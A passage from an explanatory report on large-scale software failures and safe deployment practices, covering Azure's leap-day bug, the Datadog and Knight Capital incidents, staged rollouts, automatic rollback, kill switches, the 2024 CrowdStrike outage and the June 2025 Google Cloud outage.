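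Azure's clusters had separate management software, but all of them contained the same leap-day fault. When a new virtual machine started, it created a security certificate valid for one year and set the end date by adding one to the year. On February 29, 2012, this gave the nonexistent date February 29, 2013, and the machine failed to start. After three failures, the management software treated the physical server as broken and moved its virtual machines to other servers, where the same thing happened. A limit on broken servers in each cluster halted this cascade. Dividing the service into clusters therefore helped engineers contain the failure, although it did not prevent the fault from being triggered. Most applications that used several virtual machines stayed available, but Microsoft still had to stop customers from deploying or changing applications in every cluster worldwide, which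 it had never done before.

Datadog, a company that monitors other companies' software, ran its five regions on three different cloud providers, with no direct connections between the regions and no shared control plane. On March 8, 2023, all five failed within an hour. Bernaille (2023), in *2023-03-08 incident*, traces the fault to a version of the Ubuntu operating system that Datadog had started to introduce the previous November. Datadog usually updates a few machines at a time and waits between a week and a month at each step. By March, more than 90% of the fleet had the new version.

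In that version, whenever a networking component started, it deleted any routing rules it did not recognize. This did no harm on a new machine, because Datadog's own rules did not exist yet. On March 7 Ubuntu released a security patch that restarted the component on machines already in use. Datadog applied its own patches region by region, but had never turned off Ubuntu's automatic updates, which by default ran in every region between 6:00 and 7:00 UTC. More than 60% of Datadog's machines lost their network connection. Lê-Quôc (2023) writes in *2023-03-08 Incident* that the engineers who first responded did not know the automatic updates linked the regions. Restoring all services took about 27 hours.

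A small calculation shows how much such cases matter. Suppose a share *g* of incidents have triggers that reach every cell, and the rest stay in one of *n* equal cells. The average incident then affects

*g* + (1 − *g*)/*n*

of the users. If *g* is 20%, ten cells reduce the average from 100% to 28%, but 100 cells reduce it only to 20.8%. Beyond a certain point, more cells hardly help, and the operator does better by looking for triggers that the cells have in common.

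Some of these triggers can be staggered so that they don't reach every cell at once. If Datadog's regions had installed automatic updates on different days, engineers would have seen the first region fail before the others updated. Similarly, drives bought at different times would not all reach 32,768 hours of operation together. The arrival of February 29 can't be staggered, but a test cell with its clock set a few days ahead might have revealed the Azure fault early.

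Operators can also make cells differ slightly. The Paper Trail's *Availability in AWS' Physalia* describes how Amazon gives each Physalia cell a "color" and releases software to one color at a time. Until the release is complete, some cells still run the old version and should survive a fault that only the new one contains. The staggered release doesn't protect against a fault present in both versions, and the cells are identical again once every color has the new version.

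## Staged rollout, automatic rollback and kill switches before 2024

While cells limit how many users a faulty machine can harm, a staged rollout limits how many machines receive the fault before someone notices it. By 2023 the largest operators had automated most of this work. *Conveyor* (Grubic, Wang and colleagues, 2023) reports that 97% of Meta's release pipelines for services that run in containers (isolated packages of software) needed no human approval, compared with 12% of services in early 2018. Because nobody was watching most releases, safety depended on alarms that could detect harm and on a reliable way to restore the previous version.

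### One change on its way to every region

Amazon's method, as Liguori described it in 2020, is a good example. Suppose a programmer changes how a service handles requests. A colleague reviews the code, and no one has to look at it again after that. Some teams' checklists ask the reviewer whether existing monitoring covers the change and whether the team could roll it back without trouble. AWS explains that software then takes the change through several steps:

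1. It builds the program, tests it and installs it in a series of trial environments. The last of these resembles the real service and covers several regions, which are geographic areas with their own data centers.
2. It installs the change on "one box" in the first real region, usually a single virtual machine. This box handles at most 10% of the requests in its region or zone (a separate part of a region).
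3. It updates the other machines there, one zone or cell at a time. It replaces at most a third of the machines at once, so that the rest can carry the load.
4. It repeats this in a second region, then in three at once, then in up to 12, and finally in the rest. Amazon had 24 regions at the time.

Amazon deploys first to a quiet region, so a bad change harms few customers. It then deploys to a busy region, because customers there will probably use every part of the new code. Deploying to every region one at a time would be safer but could take weeks, so Amazon groups the later regions into waves.

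Slow releases also delay repairs. Facebook had a widely reported outage in 2014 from a fault that its engineers had fixed two months earlier. According to Grubic and colleagues, the fix was in the code repository, but nobody had released a new version. Amazon lets teams shorten the bake time for urgent changes such as security fixes, but its most senior engineers must review the change first, and people monitor the release.

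### How an alarm starts a rollback

Amazon's rollback alarm combines the alarms of all the services a team runs, because a change to one service can break another. If the combined alarm goes off during a release or its bake time, the release system returns all of the team's ongoing releases in that region to the previous version. This undoes some harmless changes but saves the time needed to find the faulty one.

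The one box also has its own alarm. Some teams install a change on 5% of their machines at a time but roll it back on 33% at a time. The system doesn't start a release while an alarm is active, or at night or on weekends, when engineers take longer to respond.

If the trigger for a fault arrives a month after the release, the same alarm calls an engineer, but no rollback starts.

Google had a similar policy, which Hilton (2017), in *Reliable releases and rollbacks*, sums up as "rollbacks are normal". A team that suspects its new release rolls back first and investigates afterwards. Google preferred this to the quick fix that engineers are often tempted to write, because it had seen many hurried fixes fail or make things worse. Even a successful fix can expose other latent faults, because the hurried version has had less testing. Hilton advises teams that have not rolled back for a few weeks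 to do so for practice, while the new version is working well.

### Feature flags and kill switches

A feature flag is a configuration option that determines whether a program runs a particular piece of code. AWS explains that operators can install a feature with its flag off, so that customers don't see it, and then turn it on gradually, as they would with a canary.

A feature flag can also serve as a kill switch. Flags used in ordinary releases can change slowly, and Amazon sends flag changes through the same stages and automatic rollback as code because a bad change can do just as much damage. A kill switch is for emergencies and has to work quickly wherever the fault is. That leaves little time for a staged rollout, so its operators need to test it beforehand.

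During a YouTube outage in 2016, Google engineers tried to relieve overloaded machines by dropping some of the traffic, but this set off a chain of further failures. In *Lessons Learned from Twenty Years of Site Reliability Engineering*, Walcer, Guliani and colleagues recommend testing such measures before an emergency. They also recommend identifying a "Big Red Button", a simple action that reverses whatever caused the trouble, before making any risky change. Google once narrowly avoided a major outage because the engineer who had submitted a change unplugged the desktop computer it was spreading from.

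Flags also make programs harder to test. Twenty independent flags allow more than a million combinations, too many to test. The code behind a flag stays in the program until someone deletes it, even if nobody has used the feature for years.

### When rollback is unsafe

Rollback can fail even if both versions work well on their own. For example, if a new version starts compressing the data it stores, the old version cannot read that data after a rollback. In a large service, this problem can occur during the release itself, because some machines still run the old version and may need data that the new one has written. AWS's *Ensuring rollback safety during deployments* says that changes in how programs store or exchange data are the most common reason why a team cannot roll back.

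Even a harmless-looking change to one number can make a new software version incompatible with the old one. Suppose two servers send each other a signal every five seconds, and each assumes the other has failed if no signal arrives in time. If a new version sends the signal every ten seconds, every server on the old version will cut its connections to servers on the new one.

Amazon avoids this with a two-step release. In AWS's example, a service's owners want to change the format of its stored data from XML to JSON.

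| Version | Can read | Writes | Can the team go back one version? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Original | XML | XML | – |
| 2. Prepare | XML and JSON | XML | Yes, because no JSON data exists yet |
| 3. Activate | XML and JSON | JSON | Yes, because version 2 can read JSON |

For the signal, the first step would make every server willing to wait ten seconds, and the second would make them send less often.

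The method requires every server to finish the first step before any server begins the second. Many release tools report success once a minimum number of machines are healthy, so AWS checks each server explicitly. The team can't return from version 3 to version 1, so it usually waits a few days between steps to be sure it won't need to. The team must also keep the code that reads XML until it has rewritten all the old data. Amazon tests a change by installing it on half of a trial fleet, then on the whole fleet, and then rolling it back, while requests keep arriving.

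Hilton recommends the same approach for databases. The team first releases a version that has no new features but can handle the new database layout, then changes the layout, and only then releases the features.

None of this helps if the old version has a fault of its own.

### Knight Capital, August 2012

Knight Capital was an American broker that handled about 10% of trading in US-listed shares. On August 1, 2012, it mistakenly bought and sold millions of shares for about 45 minutes because of a software failure, and lost more than $460 million. These details come from *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), by the SEC, the US securities regulator.

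Knight's order router took large "parent" orders and sent smaller "child" orders to the exchanges to fill them. It still contained a function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. A counter was supposed to stop Power Peg once the exchanges had filled the parent order. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to an earlier part of the program and did not retest Power Peg. After that, the function would send orders indefinitely if anything activated it.

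In July 2012 Knight wrote new code for a New York Stock Exchange trading program that would begin on August 1. The code was supposed to replace Power Peg, and it reused the flag that had once turned Power Peg on. Starting July 27, Knight installed the code on a few servers at a time, but a technician missed one of the eight servers and nobody checked. The staged installation did not reveal the mistake because the flag would not be used until the trading program began.

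The only warning was a series of 97 e-mails containing the words "Power Peg disabled", which a Knight system sent to staff from 8:01 a.m. on August 1. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and nobody acted on them before the market opened at 9:30. Seven servers then handled the new orders correctly, while the eighth ran Power Peg and sent child orders without stopping.

Knight had no procedure for such an emergency, so its engineers looked for the fault while the router continued trading. In one attempted fix, they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working. Those servers still contained Power Peg, and incoming orders still carried the flag, so the rollback caused the same failure there. The router turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades, leaving Knight with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares and $3.15 billion in short positions.

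The old version had worked until then only because no orders used the flag. The rollback restored the faulty code and left the trigger in place. Disconnecting the router from the market would have stopped new orders from adding to the losses, whichever version each server ran.

### Automatic stops in trading

US rules already required brokers to have controls that could have stopped this. The SEC adopted its market access rule in November 2010, and brokers had to begin complying in July 2011. The rule required brokers with direct access to the market to block three kinds of order automatically:

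- orders that would take a customer or the whole firm past a credit or capital limit set in advance
- orders with a clearly wrong price or size, judged one by one or over a short period
- orders that appear to be duplicates.

Someone normally has to decide to use a kill switch, whereas these controls act before an order leaves the firm. The SEC also criticized Knight for having no procedure to halt the router when it behaved abnormally and no clear guidance on when staff should disconnect a faulty system. It fined Knight $12 million in the first case it brought under the rule (SEC, 2013).

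Knight had limits, but nothing connected them to the router. Its unexplained trades went into an account with a $2 million limit, and senior staff saw the positions growing when the market opened. The screen they used did not show the limits, sent no alerts and fell behind when trading was heavy.

Knight built up $6.65 billion of unwanted positions in 45 minutes, an average of about $2.5 million a second. At that rate, the router would have reached the $2 million limit in about a second. Even an automatic limit of $200 million would have stopped it in about 80 seconds, and Knight would have lost about $14 million if losses grew in proportion to positions.

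This kind of limit suits latent faults because it works even when nobody knows which fault has been triggered. It needs only a measure of harm that does not depend on the faulty program. The main drawback is that a tight limit may stop legitimate trading on an unusual day. Knight missed an earlier chance to add such a limit in October 2011, when it lost nearly $7.5 million because a system traded using leftover test data. It repaired that system without considering whether others needed a general stop.

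### Results at Meta and Slack

Alarms that trigger a rollback can miss a bad release or reverse a good one. Grubic and colleagues measured both errors at Meta over three weeks in April and May 2023. For ordinary services, 5.4% of deployments failed, mostly on health checks. Engineers later reversed or patched 0.92% of the releases that had finished. This is an upper limit on the faults that the checks missed, since some reversals had other reasons. For Meta's largest services, the figure was 3.14%.

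False alarms were much more common. People let a deployment continue despite a health warning in 11.5% of cases for ordinary services and 41.3% for the largest. Owners of large services set strict limits to be safe, but staff who regularly overrule warnings may also overrule a real one.

Failures at Meta tended to appear either very early or very late in a release. Small slowdowns, for example, sometimes became visible only when the new version ran at large scale. Grubic and colleagues therefore recommend updating one entire region midway through a release, rather than leaving all full regions until the last stage.

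At Slack, changes by its own staff triggered 73% of the incidents that affected customers. The company began a program to make releases safer in mid-2023 and introduced automatic rollback around April 2024. By January 2025, hours of customer impact had fallen 90% from their peak, according to Slack's *Deploy Safety*. That figure probably overstates the effect of rollback, because it is measured from the worst quarter and Slack was making other improvements at the same time, but the sharp drop after automatic rollback began is still encouraging.

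### Gandalf: finding the release responsible

Amazon can reverse all of one team's recent releases. That would be much harder on Microsoft's Azure, where many teams' updates reached the same machines on the same day. Gandalf, Azure's monitoring system, therefore tried to identify which update caused a failure, as Li and colleagues describe.

Gandalf sorts error messages into types and uses the previous 30 days to forecast how often each type should occur. A count more than four standard deviations from the forecast is an anomaly. Each fault on a machine then counts as a vote against every update that reached the machine shortly before it, and as a veto for every update that arrived afterwards, because an update can't cause an earlier fault. The score for each update is

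S = Σ *w*ᵢ log((*P*ᵢ − *B* + 1)/(*B* + 1)).

Here *P*ᵢ is the number of votes within 1 hour, 24 hours, 72 hours or the whole time since the update. The weights *w*ᵢ are 8, 4, 2 and 1, so quick failures count most. *B* is the number of vetoes over 72 hours, and the sum includes only periods with more votes than vetoes.

Suppose a fault appears on 40 machines that each received update X less than an hour before and update Y two days before. With no vetoes, and using natural logarithms, X scores 15 × log 41, or about 56. Y gets votes only in the two longest periods and scores 3 × log 41, or about 11. Gandalf would identify X as the more likely cause. But if the same fault had also occurred on 30 machines before X arrived, X would score about −16.

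Gandalf then rules out a suspected update unless it accounts for at least 80% of the machines with the fault, and gives less weight to older updates. Finally, a statistical model trained on past releases uses the number of machines and customers affected to determine whether to stop the release. The quick analysis takes about five minutes and the slower one about three hours.

In eight months of use in 2018, Gandalf caught 155 critical failures in updates to Azure's data plane. Its alarms were correct 92.4% of the time (precision). Li and colleagues report that it caught 100% of real problems (recall), meaning that no bad update caused a serious outage. Azure stopped 99.2% of the suspicious updates before they reached full production. Gandalf also cut the time to update the whole fleet by more than half, since teams no longer had to settle each doubtful alarm by e-mail.

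For the control plane, Gandalf monitored more than 1,200 regional releases and raised 39 alarms, two of which were false. It missed two real problems. Li and colleagues report 99.8% recall, but based on their counts, Gandalf appears to have caught 37 of 39 real problems, or about 95%. The 99.8% figure is close to the share of all releases in which it did not miss a problem.

The logs were incomplete in one of the two misses, and in the other the faulty program reported only a general timeout. People could also overrule a correct alarm. When Gandalf stopped one update in the canary regions, the team responsible insisted that the failures were unrelated, and the release manager asked to let it continue. Gandalf stopped it again in the next group of regions, and the team then found that its update was at fault.

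Latent faults were harder for Gandalf to trace. It correctly attributed crashes to a network update installed 24 hours before they began. In another case, an update deleted an important folder without causing any immediate problem. A customer later updated an operating system, which needed the folder, and Gandalf attributed the failure to the customer's update, which had triggered it, instead of the earlier update that had deleted the folder.

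Gandalf was also designed to detect only failures caused by recent releases, so the 100% recall figure does not count faults triggered long after release.

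## The CrowdStrike outage of July 2024 and staged content updates

By 2024 CrowdStrike was releasing new versions of its security software in stages, as Amazon and Meta did with their own software. But it sent its frequent content updates to all customers at once. On July 19, 2024, one of these updates triggered a fault that had been in the software since February, and about 8.5 million Windows computers crashed.

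### Two channels into the same program

CrowdStrike's main product, Falcon, puts a program called a sensor on each of a customer's computers to watch for signs of attack. According to CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024), new versions of the sensor went first to the company's own staff, then to early adopters and finally to everyone else. Customers could then choose, for each part of their fleet, to run the latest version or stay one or two versions behind.

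Attackers change their methods faster than CrowdStrike can release new sensors, so the company also sent out Rapid Response Content, which describes suspicious behavior for the sensor to look for. This content arrived in data files called channel files, several times a day according to CrowdStrike's *Technical Details* (2024). A program called the Content Validator checked each file, and CrowdStrike then released it to all customers with no canary and no bake time. Customers who stayed a version or two behind on the sensor still received new content immediately.

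CrowdStrike stresses that this content is configuration data, not code, but like any content update it could still trigger an existing fault in the sensor.

### 21 fields and 20 values

On February 28, 2024, CrowdStrike released version 7.11 of its sensor to all customers. This version added a template for detecting attacks that misuse named pipes, which are channels Windows programs use to exchange data. The template had a list of fields. CrowdStrike's analysts could later write a pattern for each field, and the sensor would compare those patterns with activity on the computer. According to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024), the template's definition listed 21 fields, but the sensor's code supplied only 20 values to compare.

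One kind of pattern is a wildcard, which matches anything. If the 21st field contains a wildcard, the sensor has no need to look at the 21st value, so it makes no difference that the value is missing. Every set of patterns that CrowdStrike tried before July had a wildcard in that field:

- The automated tests used 12 fixed cases. An employee had chosen their data by hand, with a wildcard in the 21st field each time.
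- A stress test on March 5 used patterns that matched any possible value, to see whether the feature would overload the computer or disturb other software.
- CrowdStrike sent customers one set of patterns on March 5 and three more between April 8 and April 24. All four worked normally.

Matching every possible value was one of the few tests that could never expose this fault. Certification did not help either, because the Microsoft testing program for each new Windows sensor uses the channel files that exist at the time, so it can't cover content that analysts write months later.

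At 04:09 UTC on July 19, CrowdStrike released two more sets of patterns, one of which had a specific pattern in the 21st field. The validator checked that set against the template's definition, which specified 21 inputs, and approved it. The next time Windows notified the sensor about a named pipe, the sensor tried to read the 21st value.

The list the sensor read from had only 20 entries, each giving the memory address of a piece of text, so the sensor read whatever lay just past the end of the list and treated it as an address. This is called an out-of-bounds read. The code checked that the address was not zero. In the crash that CrowdStrike analyzed, the address passed this check but did not point to valid memory, and Windows crashed when the sensor tried to use it.

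The staged release of version 7.11 could not have revealed the fault, because no content used the 21st field yet. CrowdStrike released the first content that did on July 19, through the channel that had no staged rollout.

### Why withdrawing the file did not repair the machines

CrowdStrike withdrew the file at 05:27, after 78 minutes. Computers that connected later never received it, but those that had already crashed stayed down.

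Part of the sensor runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system. When an ordinary program fails, Windows closes it and everything else keeps running. Microsoft's *Windows Security best practices for integrating and managing security tools* (2024) explains that kernel code can't fail and restart this way, so a serious error there stops the whole computer. Security companies accept the risk because kernel software can observe the entire system and is hard to disable, even for an attacker with administrator rights. It can also start before most malicious software does, so CrowdStrike's driver (its kernel component) loads early in startup.

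Because the driver loaded early in startup, many machines got stuck in a loop. A machine would restart, load the driver, read the faulty file from its disk and crash again before it could download the corrected one. CrowdStrike had a safe earlier configuration and a working way to send it, but a rollback also requires the machine to stay running long enough to receive it.

Someone therefore had to restart each affected machine in safe mode, which loads only the essential parts of Windows, and delete the file, as TechTarget's *CrowdStrike outage underscores software testing dilemmas* describes. Two days after the outage, CrowdStrike's *Using the Microsoft Recovery Tool for Automated Host Remediation* (2024) described a quicker method, in which staff started the machine from a USB drive that removed the file automatically. They still had to get the drive to each machine, and they might need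 a recovery key if the disk was encrypted.

CrowdStrike's chief executive, George Kurtz, reported that more than 97% of Windows sensors were back online by July 25, according to CRN's *CrowdStrike CEO Kurtz*. CrowdStrike's *Channel File 291 Incident* (2024) puts the figure at about 99% by July 29 and notes that the number of connected sensors normally varies by about 1% from week to week. The 99% compares all connected sensors with the number before the update, including some that never crashed, so the share of crashed machines back in use was probably a little lower.

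Withdrawing the file faster would have limited the damage but not prevented it. On average, about 109,000 machines a minute received the file and crashed. Assuming a steady rate, more than a million would have crashed even if CrowdStrike had withdrawn the file after ten minutes.

### How under 1% of Windows machines caused so much disruption

Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimated that the 8.5 million affected machines were less than 1% of all Windows computers. If they had been spread evenly, a company with 1,000 computers would have lost fewer than ten and might hardly have noticed. But they all belonged to CrowdStrike's customers, and Microsoft attributed the wide effects to the many critical services those customers run. A company that buys a product like Falcon usually installs it on most of its computers, including the spares, so a single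 customer could lose a large share of its machines at once.

The timing probably made this worse. The update went out just after midnight in New York, when most office computers there would have been off, but servers and the computers that airports and hospitals use all night were on. Geer and colleagues had warned in 2003 about the monoculture of Windows itself, but a product on a small fraction of Windows machines was enough to cause this outage. The number of machines affected is therefore a poor measure of blast radius when some machines matter far more than others.

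Reliable figures for the total loss are hard to find. Geller, a reporter for Cybersecurity Dive, puts the damage at billions of dollars. ReversingLabs, a software security company, gives $10 billion "by some estimates" but no method, so the figure is only a rough guide. That would be almost $1,200 per machine, and much of it would have to be lost business, because deleting one file costs far less.

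Some individual losses are better documented. Delta, the worst-affected airline, canceled thousands of flights and did not return to normal until July 25. iTnews' *US closes probe into 2024 Delta Air Lines meltdown* reports that the US government closed its investigation of Delta's disruption in June 2026. Seven insurers paid on United Airlines' cyber insurance claim, and United is suing the eighth over a $5 million share, according to Insurance Business' *United Airlines says Homesite alone refused to pay its CrowdStrike claim* (2026).

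### What CrowdStrike changed

Some of CrowdStrike's repairs address this mistake. The tool that builds the sensor now checks that each template supplies as many values as its definition lists, and this check found no other mismatches. The sensor now supplies all 21 values. Automated tests try a specific pattern in every field of every template. Until older sensors were repaired, the validator rejected anything but a wildcard in the 21st field.

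Other repairs protect against faults that nobody has found yet. The sensor now does a bounds check, confirming that a list is long enough before reading from it. With this check, the July patterns would not have worked properly as a rule, but the computers would have kept running. CrowdStrike also now tests every new set of patterns before release. Previously, it tested only the first set for each template this way and relied on the validator for later ones.

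CrowdStrike now releases content in stages too, with a canary, bake time and rollback, and calls the successive groups rings. Cloudflare, whose network carries traffic for many websites, later made a similar change to its own configuration updates. By July 2025, CrowdStrike's sensor could also detect that its computer was crashing repeatedly and switch to safe mode without human help. This addresses the most expensive part of the outage, the visits to individual machines. CrowdStrike's *One Year Later* (2025) describes these changes but does not include the number of bad updates the rings have stopped.

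Customers now have much more control over content updates. CrowdStrike's *default_content_update_policy*, a reference page for administrators, lists four categories of content. For each one, customers can join the early-access ring or wait for general release, which they can delay by up to 72 hours. They can also stay on a fixed version, or pause any category except the one that CrowdStrike considers critical to the system.

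A delay protects a customer only if others install the update first. If every customer chose a 24-hour delay, a bad update would reach them all a day later. The early-access ring avoids this if enough customers join it and their computers resemble everyone else's.

### Microsoft's rules and the move out of the kernel

Microsoft met with security companies in September 2024 and then tightened the rules of its program for makers of antivirus and similar products. These companies must now release updates gradually, in rings, and monitor the results, according to Microsoft's *The Windows Resiliency Initiative* (2025). Companies that don't meet the requirements lose their access, Microsoft's David Weston told the trade publication CRN (*Microsoft Windows Security, Resiliency Updates*). The threat appears to have some effect. The security company WatchGuard, for example, describes its release process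 in detail in *Microsoft AMDR* to demonstrate compliance.

Microsoft also built Quick Machine Recovery, which remotely repairs computers that can't start. Microsoft's *Windows security* describes how it lets administrators send a specific fix through Windows Update without touching the computer. In an outage like CrowdStrike's, it could replace much of the repair work done with USB drives.

The most ambitious reform would let security products run outside the kernel, in user mode, where ordinary programs run. On November 17, 2026, Microsoft released its Windows endpoint security platform. It notifies security products when a program starts or a file or system setting changes, and lets them block the action. Windows also has ways to recover if one of these products causes trouble during startup.

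Security companies are only beginning to use the platform. Microsoft's *What's next* lists Sophos and one Bitdefender product for late 2026, and CrowdStrike's Falcon and a preview of Microsoft's own Defender for the first quarter of 2027. CrowdStrike plans to "augment" its kernel protection with the platform, which suggests it will keep a kernel driver. The company argued in 2025 that access to the kernel remains critical because attackers reach it by exploiting legitimate drivers.

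This is a reasonable argument for having a driver, but it doesn't follow that the driver must read new data several times a day. Defender's kernel components, for example, change at most once a month, after weeks of testing and a staged rollout that starts on Microsoft's own computers. Information about new threats can arrive several times a day, which is too often for that process. According to Microsoft's *Use safe deployment practices to safeguard and manage your environment*, those updates go only to user-mode components, where an error is much less likely to crash the computer. Microsoft still releases them gradually, but it can move faster because a mistake does less damage.

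Antivirus products are a small part of the problem, since printers, graphics cards and many other devices also come with drivers. Microsoft's *Raising the bar together* (2026) counts tens of thousands of active driver families and announces a program to move other companies' kernel drivers into user mode or replace them with Microsoft's own. The program would remove many possible causes of a crash, but replacing many companies' drivers with one standard driver would create a new monoculture.

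| Reform | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| CrowdStrike's input-count check | In use since July 27, 2024 |
| CrowdStrike's bounds check | In new code since July 25, 2024; older sensors were due to receive it by August 9 |
| Tests of every new set of patterns | In use since August 2024 |
| Content rings with bake time | In use, with a new distribution system since 2025 |
| Customer control over content | In use |
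| Self-recovery from repeated crashes | In use since 2025 |
| Microsoft's rules for security companies | In force since April 2025 |
| Quick Machine Recovery | Available since August 2025 |
| Security products outside the kernel | Platform available since November 2026; most products due in 2027 |
| US and Australian guidance on deployment | Published October 2024; voluntary |

### Does staging leave customers exposed to attack?

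Security companies have good reason to send content quickly. An attacker who has found a new method can use it on thousands of companies in a day, and most customers don't have a new detection rule while it is in a canary ring. Microsoft's *Taking steps that drive resiliency and security for Windows customers* (2024) reports that the companies at the September 2024 meeting wanted both resilience and fast, adaptable protection.

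The July update was not especially urgent. It concerned named pipes that attackers were using to control compromised computers, but CrowdStrike says its purpose was to gather data on possible new techniques. Holding it in a canary ring for an hour would have done customers very little harm. The outage delayed their protection far longer than any ring would have, because CrowdStrike stopped sending channel files and planned to resume only on August 7, according to CIS's *Guidance for CrowdStrike Windows Outage*.

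For a rough estimate, suppose that one content update in 10,000 fails this badly, or about one every five and a half years at five updates a day, and that each such failure costs $10 billion. Each unstaged update then has an expected cost of $1 million. If an hour in a 1% canary ring removes nearly all of that cost, staging is worthwhile unless the delay allows about $1 million in additional attack damage per update.

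Most updates probably fall well short of this. An hour's delay causes harm only if an attacker uses that method during that hour against a customer the new rule would have protected. A fast-spreading worm could be an exception, since it might cause billions of dollars of damage in an hour. In such an emergency, testing the update on a few thousand machines for ten minutes instead of an hour would still catch a fault that crashes computers immediately.

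In their October 2024 guidance, the US agencies CISA and FBI and Australia's ACSC leave this choice to manufacturers. They advise manufacturers to consider releasing urgent security fixes at a different speed from routine content, and to have a way to halt a rollout in an emergency. They also advise planning with extra care when automatic rollback is impossible, as it was on the crashed machines. They say customers should control the update schedule, but ACSC warns that those who stay on old versions may miss fixes for known vulnerabilities. The agencies would rather manufacturers become reliable enough that customers don't want to wait.

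### What rings would have caught

Rings would almost certainly have stopped the July fault from spreading widely. Windows programs use named pipes all the time, so a computer that received the file would soon have crashed. If each machine had a 90% chance of crashing within a few minutes, a canary group of three would have had a 99.9% chance (1 − 0.1³) of revealing the problem. With a 1% ring, at most about 85,000 machines would have crashed instead of 8.5 million. CrowdStrike could probably have prevented even those crashes by first loading the file on one of its own ordinary Windows computers.

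A crashed computer can't report an error, so the health gate would also need to count machines that have stopped reporting. If it checked only reports from working machines, it might not detect the failure.

The outage is therefore strong evidence that companies should test and stage content, but it provides little evidence about how well rings handle harder faults. Rings would miss an error that took effect only on a certain date, like Azure's leap-day fault, and they are also weak against faults that affect only a few customers. For example, a pattern might wrongly block a program that only one group of hospitals uses. If the early rings included none of the hospitals' computers, they would lose the program in the last stage. Their best protection is to put a few of their own computers in the early-access ring and delay updates to the rest, which CrowdStrike's controls now allow.

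## Shared control systems: the Google Cloud and Amazon outages of 2025

CrowdStrike released its code in stages but sent the triggering content to everyone at once. Google made a similar mistake in June 2025, in a system that checks requests for dozens of its cloud products in every region. In October 2025, a fault in the software that manages network addresses for an Amazon database disrupted much of Amazon's cloud for more than 14 hours.

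### Google Cloud, June 2025

When a customer's program sends a request to Google Cloud, a system called Service Control checks that the request is authorized and within the customer's quota. Google runs a copy of Service Control in every region, and each copy reads its policies from a database in that region.

On May 29, Google added a new kind of quota check and released the code one region at a time. According to Google's incident report, reprinted in Ventrata's *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025), the faulty code would run only when a policy change triggered it, and none did during the rollout. Each region looked healthy, so Google moved on to the next.

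At about 10:45 a.m. Pacific time on June 12, a policy change with unintended blank fields entered the databases. Google manages quotas globally, so the databases copied the new policy to every region within seconds. The new code tried to use data that wasn't there and had no error handling, so Service Control crashed in every region. It then restarted, read the same policy and crashed again.

Google's regions had separate machines and databases, but this gave no protection because the databases all held the same data. Replication is easy to overlook when planning a staged rollout because engineers think of it as storage. But if a program acts on the data, copying that data everywhere can change the program's behavior everywhere, just as a software release can.

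The outage spread to Spotify, Cloudflare, OpenAI and many other services that use Google Cloud. ThousandEyes' *Google Cloud Outage Analysis* (2025) found that Spotify requests mostly returned "unauthorized" errors, while Fitbit requests timed out or returned "service unavailable" errors. Some regions still responded normally.

### Forty minutes to press a red button

Google had built a kill switch for the new check, which it called a "red button". Its incident report gives an unusually precise record of how long a working kill switch takes:

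| Time since the crashes began | What happened |
|---|---|
| Within 2 minutes | Engineers were investigating |
| Within 10 minutes | They had found the cause and were preparing the red button |
| About 25 minutes | The red button was ready to roll out |
| Within 40 minutes | The rollout was complete, and smaller regions were starting to recover |
| About 1 hour | Google published its first notice of the outage |
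| Up to about 2 hours 40 minutes | Service Control had recovered in us-central1, one of the larger regions |

The engineers found the cause in only ten minutes, and the kill switch worked. But they needed about another half hour to prepare and deliver it, while the harmful policy had reached every region in seconds. A kill switch like this can shorten a worldwide outage, but it is much too slow to prevent one.

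The first public notice took an hour because the system for publishing it was down too. Some customers also ran their own monitoring on Google Cloud, so they lost the tools they would have used to find out what was wrong.

In us-central1, so many Service Control tasks restarted together that they overloaded the database they needed to read. Google had not given them randomized exponential backoff, in which a program waits a random time before trying again and doubles the maximum wait after each failure. If 1,000 tasks all retry every second, the database receives 1,000 requests a second, compared with about 16 if their next retries are spread randomly over 64 seconds. The tasks had no such backoff, so engineers had to slow the restarts themselves and send some of the traffic to other databases.

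Recovery time mattered more to customers than how quickly Google rolled out the red button. GitLab, which hosts and tests other companies' code, was disrupted for 2 hours and 56 minutes according to its *Incident Review* (2025), more than four times as long as the rollout took.

### Would a feature flag have caught the fault?

Google wrote that if a feature flag had protected the new code, "the issue would have been caught in staging." Google turns such flags on for its own internal projects first. In *Quick takes on the GCP public incident write-up*, Hochstein (2025) asks how staging would have revealed a fault that stayed hidden in production for two weeks.

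Turning on a flag would not have been enough to reveal this fault, which also needed a policy to trigger it. The outcome would have depended on how Google used the flag:

- If engineers had turned it on everywhere before June 12 without trying such a policy, the outage would have been the same.
- If they had turned it on in only a few regions by June 12, only those regions would have crashed.
- If they had tried out the new check in staging, they would have found the fault, provided that one of their test policies had the same kind of blank fields.

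Google's statement is therefore true only if turning on the flag would have prompted someone to run that test. This is plausible, because people often try a feature when they switch it on. But the test is what would have caught the fault, and Google could have run it without a flag.

Congdon (2025) suspects that the team relied on the red button instead of exposing the feature gradually, and concludes that kill switches are necessary but not sufficient. Orosz (2025), in *Why reliability is hard at scale*, estimates that flags could have shortened the outage by two thirds. That seems optimistic for us-central1. A flag that engineers could flip as soon as they found the cause would have saved up to 30 minutes, but the tasks there would probably still have restarted together and overloaded the database.

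Staging the data region by region would have been a more dependable protection. The first region to receive the policy would have crashed almost immediately, and a health gate could have kept the policy out of the others. Google promised to stage globally replicated data, even where the business wants changes to take effect everywhere at once. Hochstein wonders what new failures might follow when regions temporarily hold different data. For example, a customer might have a higher quota in one region than in another for an hour, which would be a small nuisance compared with a worldwide outage.

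Google also promised to divide Service Control into separate functions that "fail open", so that requests still go through when a check breaks. Failing open makes sense for quota checks, since letting some customers exceed their limits for an hour does little harm, but it would be dangerous for permission checks, because strangers could read private data.

Safety filters for AI models raise the same difficulty. On February 27, 2026, Google changed the configuration of a filter that all its Gemini models share. Certain requests then made the filter lose capacity, and errors increased for every Gemini model on the Vertex AI platform for nearly two hours, until a rollback took effect (Google Cloud, 2026). If the filter had failed open, the models would have stayed available, but without filtering.

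### How Amazon's database lost its address

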